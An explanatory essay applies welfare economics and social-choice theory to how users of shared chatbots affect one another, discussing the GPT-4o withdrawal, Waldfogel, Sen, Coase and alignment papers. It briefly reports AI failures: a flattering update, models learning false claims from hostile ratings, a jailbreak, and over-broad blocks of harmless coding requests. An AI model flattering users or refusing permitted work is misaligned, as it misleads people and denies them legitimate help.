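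Suppose a chatbot has a warmth setting from 0 to 1. Of its 100 users, 60 want 0.8 and 40 want 0.2, and each user's loss is the distance between the actual setting and the one she wants. If the provider sets warmth to 0.8 for everyone, the 40 lose 0.6 each, for a total loss of 24.

If the provider chose 0.8 before launch, the other 60 users didn't cause this loss, just as no other user caused the nurse's medicine warnings. If the provider can let each person choose her own value at no cost, the loss disappears and nobody else is worse off.

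Controls such as OpenAI's come close to this, because they let one model serve people who want different tones. They work less well if users never find them, or if the options don't include what users want.

### When a second version has to pay for itself

Now suppose that a setting can't produce the cooler style, and the provider has to maintain a second version at a cost of 30 units. The 40 users value it at 0.6 each. It is worth keeping if

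N × v ≥ F

where *N* is the number of users who want it, *v* is its value to each of them and *F* is the fixed cost, which doesn't depend on how many people use it.

| Users who want the second version | Total value to them | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 24 | 30 | Dropped |
| 50 | 30 | 30 | Just worth keeping |
| 60 | 36 | 30 | Worth keeping, with 6 to spare |

The 40 lose their version because there aren't ten more people like them. The economist Joel Waldfogel calls this dependence on how many others share a person's preferences a preference externality. GPT-4o's fans wanted more warmth than the majority, not less, but the same reasoning applies.

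An old model probably has substantial fixed costs. It needs its own chips, which work most efficiently on large batches of requests, and staff have to keep testing it. OpenAI has not published these costs, so outsiders can't tell whether they would be covered if 100,000 people each paid an extra $20 a month, a total of $24 million a year.

*Preference Externalities* (Waldfogel, 1999) uses an example with fruit sellers to show how newcomers can cause others to lose a product they like. A seller needs ten customers to survive. Five people will buy only apples, and another five prefer bananas but will buy apples if there are no bananas, so an apple seller can survive. Then five people arrive who will buy only bananas. A banana seller can now attract ten customers, including the five who had been settling for apples, and the apple seller closes. The five people who wanted only apples are worse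 off, although no one intended to harm them.

Something similar happened with GPT-4o. Some people presumably used it only until they found a model they liked better. When they moved to GPT-5.2, the remaining users were those who wanted only GPT-4o.

### Evidence from radio and newspapers

Waldfogel tested the idea using 1997 data from 246 American radio markets. A radio station costs about the same to run whether a thousand or a million people listen. Tastes also differed sharply between groups. For example, two formats accounted for over half of Black listening but less than 2.5 percent of other people's.

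He compared markets of different sizes, using the share of people listening in an average quarter of an hour as a sign of how well radio served them. In a market with a million more Black residents, the share of Black people listening was about 3 percentage points higher. A million more white residents raised the share of white people listening by about 0.4 points, but made no significant difference to the Black share. People benefited from neighbours with similar tastes and gained little or nothing from other neighbours.

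The number of stations also changed as the fruit example predicts. An additional million Black residents was associated with about seven more stations aimed at Black listeners and about 13 fewer aimed at white listeners. Waldfogel attributes the decrease to Black listeners who had been settling for the existing stations and left once they had their own. White people did not listen significantly less, since they still had plenty of stations. The published version of the study (Waldfogel 2003) also finds large benefits within groups and much smaller effects between them.

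Groups affected each other more harshly in newspaper markets. *Who Benefits Whom in Daily Newspaper Markets?* covers 269 American metropolitan areas, most of which had only one or two daily papers. Black residents were more likely to buy a paper where more Black people lived, and less likely where more white people did. In areas with a larger Black share of the population, newspapers assigned a larger share of their reporters to subjects such as entertainment and sport, which also got more coverage in the papers Black readers preferred. When a market has only one paper, a change that pleases one group can make the paper worse for another.

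Both studies compare different places at one time, so other differences between those places may explain part of the results. For example, radio stations may open where people already like radio. Waldfogel reduced this problem in the radio study by using only the differences in station numbers that population size could explain. The evidence is strong for local media in the 1990s but only suggestive for chatbots.

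A chatbot with one default model is more like a newspaper, because everybody gets the same product and a change in its style affects them all. A menu of models is more like radio, where listeners can choose among stations. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced the menu with a router, which made ChatGPT more like a newspaper.

Waldfogel expected satellite and internet radio to help people with unusual tastes by connecting them with similar listeners across the country. ChatGPT's market is far larger, yet OpenAI still withdrew GPT-4o. The newspaper study suggests one reason, which is that a bigger market can lead companies to spend more on each product instead of offering many more products. Fargo, North Dakota, and its surrounding area had one paper for 150,000 people. At that rate, the Chicago area would have had 53. It had the equivalent of about five, but they were longer and had many more reporters.

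Losing a product doesn't prove that the market has treated a minority unfairly. Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel make this point about radio in *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities*. In the example with 40 users, dropping the second version destroys 24 units of value and saves 30. The decision is harder to defend if 60 people together value the version at 36 but the provider can collect only half of that, because it would then drop a version worth more than it costs. A flat subscription makes this mistake more likely, because someone who loves GPT-4o pays no more than someone who barely notices which model she is using.

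### Wanting a setting for other people

So far, everyone in the warmth example has cared only about her own chatbot. Some people also care about what others use, so separate settings don't satisfy everybody. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) describes someone who wants pink walls when most of the community would prefer hers to be white. He thought a society should let her choose, and showed that even a very weak version of this freedom can conflict with another principle that seems obvious.

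His best-known illustration has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of a racy novel. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because he wants to corrupt Prude more than he wants to read it himself (Crooked Timber, *Lewd and Prude*, 2009). Lewd's second choice is to read it, and his last is for nobody to read it.

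- If the choice is between Prude reading and nobody reading, it is Prude's business, so nobody reading wins.
- If the choice is between Lewd reading and nobody reading, it is Lewd's business, so Lewd reading wins.
- Both men prefer Prude reading to Lewd reading, so by the Pareto principle, which holds that society should prefer whatever everyone prefers, Prude reading wins.

The results form a cycle, so whichever outcome society picks, another beats it. If each man cared only about his own reading, Lewd would read the book, Prude would not, and there would be no conflict.

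The warmth example can illustrate a similar problem numerically, though Sen's proof uses only rankings. Suppose users can choose their own settings for free, but each of the 60 who like warmth loses 0.5 from knowing that the others have a colder chatbot, for a total loss of 30. If everyone had to use a warmth of 0.8, the other 40 would lose only 24 in total. A provider that simply added up these losses would take away a free setting because of what some users want for others.

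Most of GPT-4o's defenders wanted it for themselves, and their access wouldn't have changed anyone else's chatbot. People who merely find their attachment distasteful have a much weaker objection than a mother who thinks a warm chatbot endangers her son, because she is worried about harm. Her objection still needs evidence of that harm, and the number of people who dislike companion chatbots isn't such evidence.

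### Voting on a shared default

Sometimes a provider can't give everyone a separate setting and has to choose one for all. Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, compare ways to combine people's preferences about a model's answers. They describe answers by a list of features and assume that a person's benefit is a weighted sum of them:

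U_n = θ_n · ψ

Here θ_n lists how much person *n* cares about each feature, and ψ (psi) summarises how the model's choices shift those features, averaged over the questions people ask. Because the formula is a simple sum, the researchers can calculate exactly who gains and who loses under each rule.

One rule is to hold a vote on every choice between two answers, and another is to pick a person at random each time and do what she would want. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that nobody can gain from lying under either rule. People can gain from lying if the rule is a plain average. In the warmth example, the average of what people want is 0.56, but the 60 could raise it to 0.68 by all claiming to want 1.0.

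A third approach maximises the total benefit while guaranteeing each person a minimum. The table illustrates all three approaches with the warmth example, but it measures loss by distance instead of following the researchers' formula.

| Rule | Setting | Loss for each of the 60 | Loss for each of the 40 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 24 |
| A random user decides each answer | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.24 on average | 0.36 on average | 28.8 |
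| Nobody may lose more than 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 30 |
| Everyone chooses her own | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The minority does better under the second and third rules, but the total loss is higher. Wojtowicz and colleagues found a similar trade-off in the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. When they maximised total benefit, some people ended up worse off than if the model had picked between answers at random. The same happened when they picked a random person or used ordinary training on pooled ratings. A guaranteed minimum removed the worst losses, but stricter minimums reduced the average benefit more. A small number of people with unusual preferences accounted for that drop.

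These results depend on the weighted-sum assumption, which may not fit someone who values a model's personality as a whole. The proofs about lying also require the provider to announce in advance how likely it is to choose each person. A random choice can serve a minority very badly if the minority cares a lot about something that hardly matters to the majority.

GPT-4o's fans, at 0.1 percent of users, would lose any majority vote. A random draw would give them the style they want in about one answer in a thousand, which is useless to someone who wants a consistent companion. A guaranteed minimum might have helped them more. But no voting rule can determine who should vote, whether wishes about other people's chatbots should count, or whether everybody needs the same answer.

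### What competition between providers can settle

Someone who dislikes one provider's choices can also switch to another. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask when competing providers with aims of their own will serve a user as well as a provider that fully shared hers. Their main condition is that some mixture of the providers' aims comes close to the user's:

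u_user ≈ w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + w_kU_k + c

The *U*s are the providers' aims, the weights *w* can't be negative, and *c* is a constant. Suppose a doctor wants the best treatment for her patients. Each drug company's model also favours good treatments, but is biased toward the company's own drugs. If every relevant company offers a model, the biases cancel out in the average, and the condition holds even though no single model is unbiased. If the doctor can test all the models and choose the best, competition pushes the companies to offer her one that is nearly as useful as an unbiased model.

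*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends this to many users with different aims. A similar condition protects every user if providers can give each user a personalised model. The condition isn't enough if each provider has to offer everybody the same model. In one example, all the providers end up offering models that give users no useful information. A provider may withhold information because it dislikes what some users would do with it, and the other users lose that information too.

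When someone with very different aims joins, existing users keep their protection if models are personalised, but can lose it if everyone gets the same one. Under some further assumptions, a stricter condition can protect people who share a model. It requires each relevant provider's aims to be a mixture of its users' aims. In a test on opinion-survey data, with demographic groups as users and language models as providers, the stricter condition fitted less well, with errors about 40 percent larger.

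Both papers support personalisation as an answer to disputed defaults. But they measure how well a model helps someone make a decision, and they assume that users can find and choose the best model on offer. They also leave out the fixed cost of keeping a version available, so in their analysis its survival doesn't depend on how many people share a taste for it. They therefore have little bearing on someone who wants GPT-4o in particular, which no rival can sell.

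Some fans have tried to replace GPT-4o by training their own imitations on its answers. Others want OpenAI to release the weights. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) describes a proposal of 7 October by a campaigner called BlueBeba, who asks only for the finished model, without the training data or methods. He argues that OpenAI can't call GPT-4o outdated enough to retire and also valuable enough to withhold forever.

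Releasing the weights would let other companies offer GPT-4o, and OpenAI would no longer have to pay to run it. A small company might survive on far fewer customers than OpenAI thinks worth serving. OpenAI could still reasonably refuse, because a retired model may reveal methods to rivals. OpenAI also couldn't take the weights back if the model harmed people, or make others keep any safeguards.

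## Which of the effects are externalities

GPT-4o's fans lost their chatbot partly because other people preferred newer models, and Claude's subscribers waited longer partly because other people ran agents all night. A provider can reasonably charge for slowing a queue, but nobody would charge people for changing their taste in chatbots. Four questions help to separate such cases:

- Conduct: would the effect change if the other users had acted differently?
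- Settings: would it vanish if everyone could have their own setting at no cost?
- Decision: does it pass through a decision that the provider or a government could have made otherwise?
- Payment: does the person causing it bear the cost?

Only conduct and payment are part of the definition of an externality. The questions about settings and decisions help show which remedy could work and who should provide it.

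A setting here means a choice about how the model behaves for one user. Giving every subscriber a private computer would end queues, but that is extra hardware, not a setting. A setting also has a downside if it lets someone hurt other people. For example, a switch that turned off Grok's editing block would help both the swimwear shop and the man who wants to edit the clothes off a colleague in a photo.

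| Effect on other users | Would different conduct change it? | Would free settings remove it? | Did a provider or government decide on it? | Does the person causing it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More flattery after the April 2025 update | Probably, as a group | Only for those who would choose candour | Yes | No |
| False claims learned from hostile ratings | Yes, in experiments | No | Only on training with ratings | No |
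| Harmless coding requests blocked on Fable 5 | Probably | No | Yes | No |
| Photo edits blocked on Grok | Yes, as a group | No | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT's limits on adults to protect others | Yes, as a group | No | Yes | No, but many suffered worse |
| Slow answers and usage caps on Claude | Yes | No | On the caps, and on how many servers to rent | Partly, if they pay for each use |
| Text revealed through a shared cache | Yes | No | Only on sharing the cache | No |
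| Job letters that employers trust less | Yes, as a group | No | No | Only a tiny share |
| The withdrawal of GPT-4o | Yes, as a group | Yes | Yes | No |

### Where the answers conflict

The job applicant's loss is the clearest externality of the nine. Her letter is worth less because other people use chatbots, no setting could restore its value, and no provider or government decided to reduce it. But some of her loss is ordinary competition from able people who write badly on their own, and hardly any of it depends on sharing a model. Among the effects that do depend on sharing a model, the leak through a shared cache is the clearest externality. The nurse's case is the weakest, because the provider added the warnings she dislikes before launch, no other user caused them, and a free setting would remove them.

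GPT-4o is the only case in which settings that cost nothing to provide would have removed the whole loss. Keeping an old version costs money, so the loss was a preference externality, but the other users had no reason to behave differently. Charging people who moved to GPT-5.2 would have punished them for preferring it.

In the Claude row, the delay at a busy hour is an externality that arises within seconds, without anyone at Anthropic deciding on it. Anthropic does decide on the usage cap, which belongs in the table only to the extent that it responds to such delays.

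ChatGPT's protections also meet the definition. "Conduct" is an odd word for what a person does in a crisis, but the definition doesn't depend on blame. The order to preserve deleted ChatGPT conversations is a more doubtful case, because nobody showed that any users had copied articles and deleted the evidence.

Five rows are marked "as a group" because one person's conduct rarely matters alone. If any single Grok user had behaved better, xAI would still have blocked the edits. But a single incident still has an expected cost, because it might be the one that triggers a restriction. Suppose a provider will restrict a feature after some number of incidents, equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10,000, and the restriction would cost other users $1 million. Each incident then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering the restriction, so its expected cost to them is $100. Once the restriction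 is in place, further incidents add nothing to this cost, though they may hurt their victims as much as the earlier ones did.

### Whose doing is a restriction?

On the narrow view, a restriction is the provider's own choice among several possible responses to misuse, and a user who objects to it is disagreeing with a policy. The same misuse can lead to different rules. Within a week, xAI took image tools away from everyone who didn't pay and then blocked certain edits for everyone. The people using the tools to undress strangers in images had not changed what they did between the two announcements, so xAI was responsible for the difference in what innocent users lost.

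Blaming the misusers also gives the provider an excuse. It could save money by using a crude classifier, then tell its customers that a few misusers were at fault. And if misusers had to pay for the resulting restrictions, they would owe more when the provider was careless.

On the broad view, the harm done by misuse includes the effects of predictable responses to it. Imagine that a passenger at an airport claims to have a bomb and the police clear the terminal. The police could have ignored him, but people who missed their flights would be right to count that among the harms he caused. A provider whose tool is producing thousands of abusive images an hour has about as little real choice, because doing nothing would leave the victims to bear the harm and might break the law. If the effects of restrictions weren't counted, companies and governments would underestimate the harm done by misuse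 and spend too little on preventing it.

Each view is right about part of the loss. The misuse accounts for what other users would have lost under the narrowest adequate response, and the provider's choice accounts for the rest:

actual loss = loss under the narrowest adequate rule + extra loss from the rule chosen

Suppose an adequate rule would have cost other users $10 million, but the provider adopts one that costs them $50 million. The misuse accounts for $10 million of that cost, and the provider's choice of rule accounts for the other $40 million.

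By this division, people who misused Grok's image editing caused most of the loss from the block on it, while xAI caused free users to lose their other image tools. OpenAI protected nobody by not telling people when its router had switched models, so that part of the complaint is about OpenAI.

Responsibility for the loss in the Fable 5 case is harder to divide because the severity of the jailbreak is disputed. The less the jailbreak added to what other models already offered, the more of the loss the government and Anthropic caused. Making Amazon's researchers pay for even the unavoidable part of the loss would discourage future reports of jailbreaks.

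People will disagree about which rules are adequate. It is fairer to compare each rule with what a competent provider could have done with the same time and information than to compare a rule written overnight with one that took a year. The longer a rushed rule stays in force, the harder it is to blame on the misusers, because the provider has had more time to improve it.

### Coase and the smoking chimney

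In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase gave a reason not to look for a single culprit. If A's activity harms B, stopping it harms A, so he thought the aim should be "to avoid the more serious harm". In one of his examples, a confectioner's machinery disturbed a doctor next door. Protecting the doctor meant producing less confectionery, so the right choice depended on whether the doctor's work or the lost confectionery was worth more.

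Another of Coase's examples closely resembles the dispute over restrictions. A man made his house taller and stacked timber on the roof, which trapped the smoke from his neighbour's chimney and filled the neighbour's rooms with it. The judges on appeal held that the neighbour had caused the nuisance himself by lighting fires. Coase replies that both men caused it, since removing either the wall or the fires would have ended it. The judges blamed only the neighbour because they took the wall for granted. Similarly, people who hold the narrow view take the misuse for granted and blame the rule, while those who hold the broad view do the reverse.

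Coase's approach suits ChatGPT's protections, because neither group of users did anything wrong, but it is a poor fit for Grok. Stopping a man from using Grok to undress a colleague in a photo deprives him of something he wanted, but few people would weigh his disappointment against her humiliation. Coase asked which arrangement produces the most value, and that question leaves out whether someone has a right to be left alone.

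He also argued that if bargaining cost nothing, people would reach the same arrangement whoever had the legal right. In his example, a rancher's third steer would destroy an extra $3 worth of a farmer's crops. If the rancher is liable, the steer costs him $3 in damages. If he isn't liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 not to keep the steer, and he gives up that money if he keeps it. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it earns him at least $3 more than his other costs, so the law affects who ends up richer but not the size of the herd.

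Users of a chatbot can't make such deals with one another. Coase suggests that a single owner may do better where bargaining is too expensive. Someone who owns both the pasture and the field can decide how many cattle to keep without bargaining with anyone. The chatbot's provider is in much the same position.

Coase thought that managing many different activities centrally was expensive, and he warned that general government rules would be enforced in some cases "in which they are clearly inappropriate". A provider's rules have the same weakness, as the swimwear shop found. He also thought that doing nothing was often best, because a remedy can cost more than the harm it prevents.

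### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply

Even if both sides cause a harm, someone has to bear its cost. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) suggests putting that cost on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, to minimize the total cost of the harm and its prevention.

Suppose that private details in training conversations would do $1 million of damage. A million users could each spend 30 cents' worth of time removing them, or the provider could build a filter for $100,000. If either method prevents 90 percent of the damage, the total cost, including the remaining $100,000 of damage, is $400,000 when the users do the work and $200,000 when the provider does. Making the provider pay for leaks would give it a reason to build the filter.

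When it is unclear who could avoid a harm most cheaply, Calabresi and Melamed would put the cost on the party that can most easily get the right person to act. With a shared model, this is nearly always the provider. It can pay people to report jailbreaks, charge more at busy hours and suspend accounts, which other users cannot do. The provider should therefore usually bear the cost of a spillover between users, even when a user caused it. Someone who deliberately plants false claims could have avoided the harm at no cost and deserves the blame, but the provider can still stop her more easily than other users can.

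The provider has less of an advantage over users in preventing harm outside its own service. A person who sends the curl project a worthless report could choose not to send it, while the company behind her chatbot may never learn that she sent it.

Calabresi and Melamed also distinguish three ways of protecting a right, and the cases include all of them:

- Under a property rule, nobody may take the right without the holder's agreement. The EU's ban on undressing tools works roughly like this for adults, who can consent to intimate pictures of themselves.
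- Under a liability rule, anyone may take it by paying a price that someone else sets. A Claude subscriber who pays to continue past her limit does something similar, except that Anthropic gets the money and the people she delays get nothing.
- An inalienable right is one that the holder can't sell or give up. No one can consent to sexual images of a child, and a teenager can't waive ChatGPT's limits for minors.

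Who has the right at the start matters, because people's wealth affects what they will pay. In one of Calabresi and Melamed's examples, a man who likes silence lives beside a man who likes noise. If the noisy man has the right to make noise, the amount of quiet his neighbour buys depends partly on how rich the neighbour is. Similarly, a GPT-4o fan who could afford only $20 a month to keep the model might have refused $200 a month to give it up. Whether the model was worth keeping could then depend on whether the fans had to pay to keep it or OpenAI had to pay them to give it up.

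### Does the provider already take spillovers into account?

A provider can lose subscribers when some users make the service worse for others, so it has its own incentive to reduce these spillovers. If that incentive were strong enough, regulators would not need to intervene.

It is strong enough in the theoretical market described in *The Economics of Platforms in a Walrasian Framework*. Platforms there sell memberships that specify how many people will join and of what types, and each person's price depends on her own type. A chatbot provider that worked this way would have to promise, for instance, that no more than a certain number of subscribers running agents would share a set of servers, and charge those subscribers for the delay they cause. Real subscriptions include no such promise. A provider also can't charge by type if it can't tell the types apart, and a person planning to misuse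 a model won't say so when she signs up.

Without such prices, a seller responds to the wrong customers. *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (Spence 1975) explains that prices reflect what quality is worth to customers on the verge of leaving, but not what it is worth to those who would buy the product anyway.

In symbols, let P(x, q) be the most that the *x*-th keenest customer would pay for a product of quality *q*. If the seller wants to keep all *n* of its customers, a small improvement in quality is worth

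to the seller: n × ∂P(n, q)/∂q

to the customers: Σ ∂P(x, q)/∂q, summed over x = 1, …, n

The seller's gain from an improvement depends only on how much it is worth to customer *n*, the one closest to leaving, because the price can't rise by more than she will pay for it. That gain equals the total benefit to customers only if she values the improvement as much as the average customer does.

Suppose a provider has 100 subscribers at $20 a month, of whom 90 would stay even at a somewhat higher price and ten are about to leave. A better classifier would cost $200 a month. The 90 do difficult work and would value the classifier at $5 a month each, while the ten would value it at $1 each. The classifier would therefore be worth $460 a month to the subscribers together, but the provider can raise the price by only $1 without losing the ten. That increase would bring in $100 a month, which is less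 than the classifier costs, so the provider doesn't build it.

The same incentive can make a provider add something that users as a whole would be better off without. Suppose a more flattering tone makes the service worth $3 a month more to each of the ten and $1 a month less to each of the 90. The subscribers lose $60 a month in total, but the provider can still raise the monthly price by $3 and collect an extra $300, as long as the 90 value the service enough to stay.

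Weyl (2009), in *A Price Theory of Multi-Sided Platforms*, applies Spence's idea to businesses whose customers affect one another. He concludes that a platform takes these effects into account, but only according to how much they matter to customers who are undecided about using it. His example is The New York Times, which may carry too much advertising if its loyal readers dislike ads more than the readers who might cancel do. Weyl says he has no evidence that this is true of the Times.

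The standard version of Weyl's model covers effects between two groups, such as readers and advertisers, while most spillovers in a chatbot are among its users. Weyl argues that the main result holds more generally. However, Tan and Wright (2018), in *A Price Theory of Multi-sided Platforms: Comment*, found that he had misstated his key formulas. His results explain a platform's incentive to adjust its prices slightly, which can be very different from the total error in those prices. The theory gives good reason to doubt that a provider weighs its users' losses correctly, but it doesn't show how large the mistake is.

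Spence's analysis suggests that users who strongly prefer one model are likely to do badly. A security engineer who finds Fable 5 much better than its rivals will put up with frequent false positives, so Anthropic loses little revenue by annoying her. A casual user who is ready to try another chatbot has more influence on Anthropic, even though false positives harm him less. A regulator wouldn't necessarily do better than Anthropic, because it would need to know how much the average customer values quality, which Spence calls a difficult question.

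Switching costs make it easier for a provider to ignore its users. People build up saved memories and habits, and companies write software around a particular model. If moving to a rival would cost a user $50 worth of time and a new restriction costs her $2 a month, she gains by moving only if she expects to use the service for more than about two years. Otherwise, the provider can impose the restriction without losing her.

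A provider has even less reason to worry about changes that users can't see. Suppose that sending some questions to a weaker model saves it $200 a month, but 15 customers who each pay $20 a month would leave if they noticed. If all 15 notice, the provider loses $300 a month in revenue, which is more than it saves, but if only three notice, it loses $60 and still profits from the change. ChatGPT's safety router and Claude's peak-hour limits of March 2026 both surprised users. Announcing such changes and publishing error rates would let customers react, which would give the provider a stronger reason to weigh its savings against the harm to users.

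Providers sometimes correct spillovers on their own. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days, and Anthropic greatly narrowed Fable 5's biology block within two months. In both cases, paying customers could see the problem. But cancelling a subscription couldn't protect the women in Grok's pictures, and it can't protect employers who read chatbot-written letters or programmers who check false bug reports. A company's wish to keep its customers protects outsiders only when they can threaten it with bad publicity or the law.

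So the claim is partly true of spillovers among customers, especially visible ones that would make wavering customers leave, but it doesn't hold for most harm to people who aren't customers.

### Direct and social alignment

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. An AI system is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it pursues the broader goals of society, taking into account its effects on everyone. They define the operator as whoever creates, runs and controls the system. For ChatGPT, this is OpenAI, not the person typing.

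A developer might build a recommendation system that keeps people on a social network but also makes politics more polarised. If the polarisation dismays him, he has given the system too narrow a goal, which is a failure of direct alignment. If he learns of it and carries on, the system is doing what he wants while harming other people, which is a failure of social alignment.

The April 2025 update was a failure of direct alignment, since OpenAI had not wanted the model to flatter users and withdrew the update. It would also be a failure of direct alignment if a model learned false claims from hostile ratings. Fable 5's safety margin is different because Anthropic intended it to block many harmless requests, and whether the protection was worth the lost work is an open question. Better engineering can fix a failure of direct alignment, but it can only ease a social trade-off, because somebody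 still has to choose how much protection to have.

Korinek and Balwit think society should weigh the costs and benefits of externalities properly, not try to eliminate every one. They also accept that people often disagree about what is best. People may all prefer A to both B and C but disagree on how to rank B and C, so their shared preferences form only a partial ordering. Nearly everyone agrees that an image tool should not make sexual pictures of children, but people disagree about how warm a chatbot should be by default and how much inconvenience adults should accept to protect teenagers.

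If people agree that an effect is harmful, providers and users should be made to take account of the harm they cause. Calling one side's loss an externality doesn't resolve a disagreement, because changing the rule would impose a loss on the other side. Korinek and Balwit suggest that society may want to leave some of these choices to the operator, as it leaves companies free to design their own products. More divisive choices need a political process that people on both sides can accept.

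### Matching remedies to routes

On the training route, the provider can filter out suspicious ratings and private details before they affect the weights. On the infrastructure route, it can reduce congestion by charging more at busy hours, and guard against leaks by isolating people who don't trust one another, with separate caches. When misuse leads to a stricter usage policy, the provider can verify users and restore access for those whose identity is good evidence that they have permission, as in security work. Individual settings are enough to accommodate most differences in taste.

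A collective decision makes sense when the same rule has to apply to everyone, such as the level of protection for children. It may also be the only way to deal with some effects in the outside world. If one company stopped its chatbot from writing application letters, for example, applicants would use another company's.
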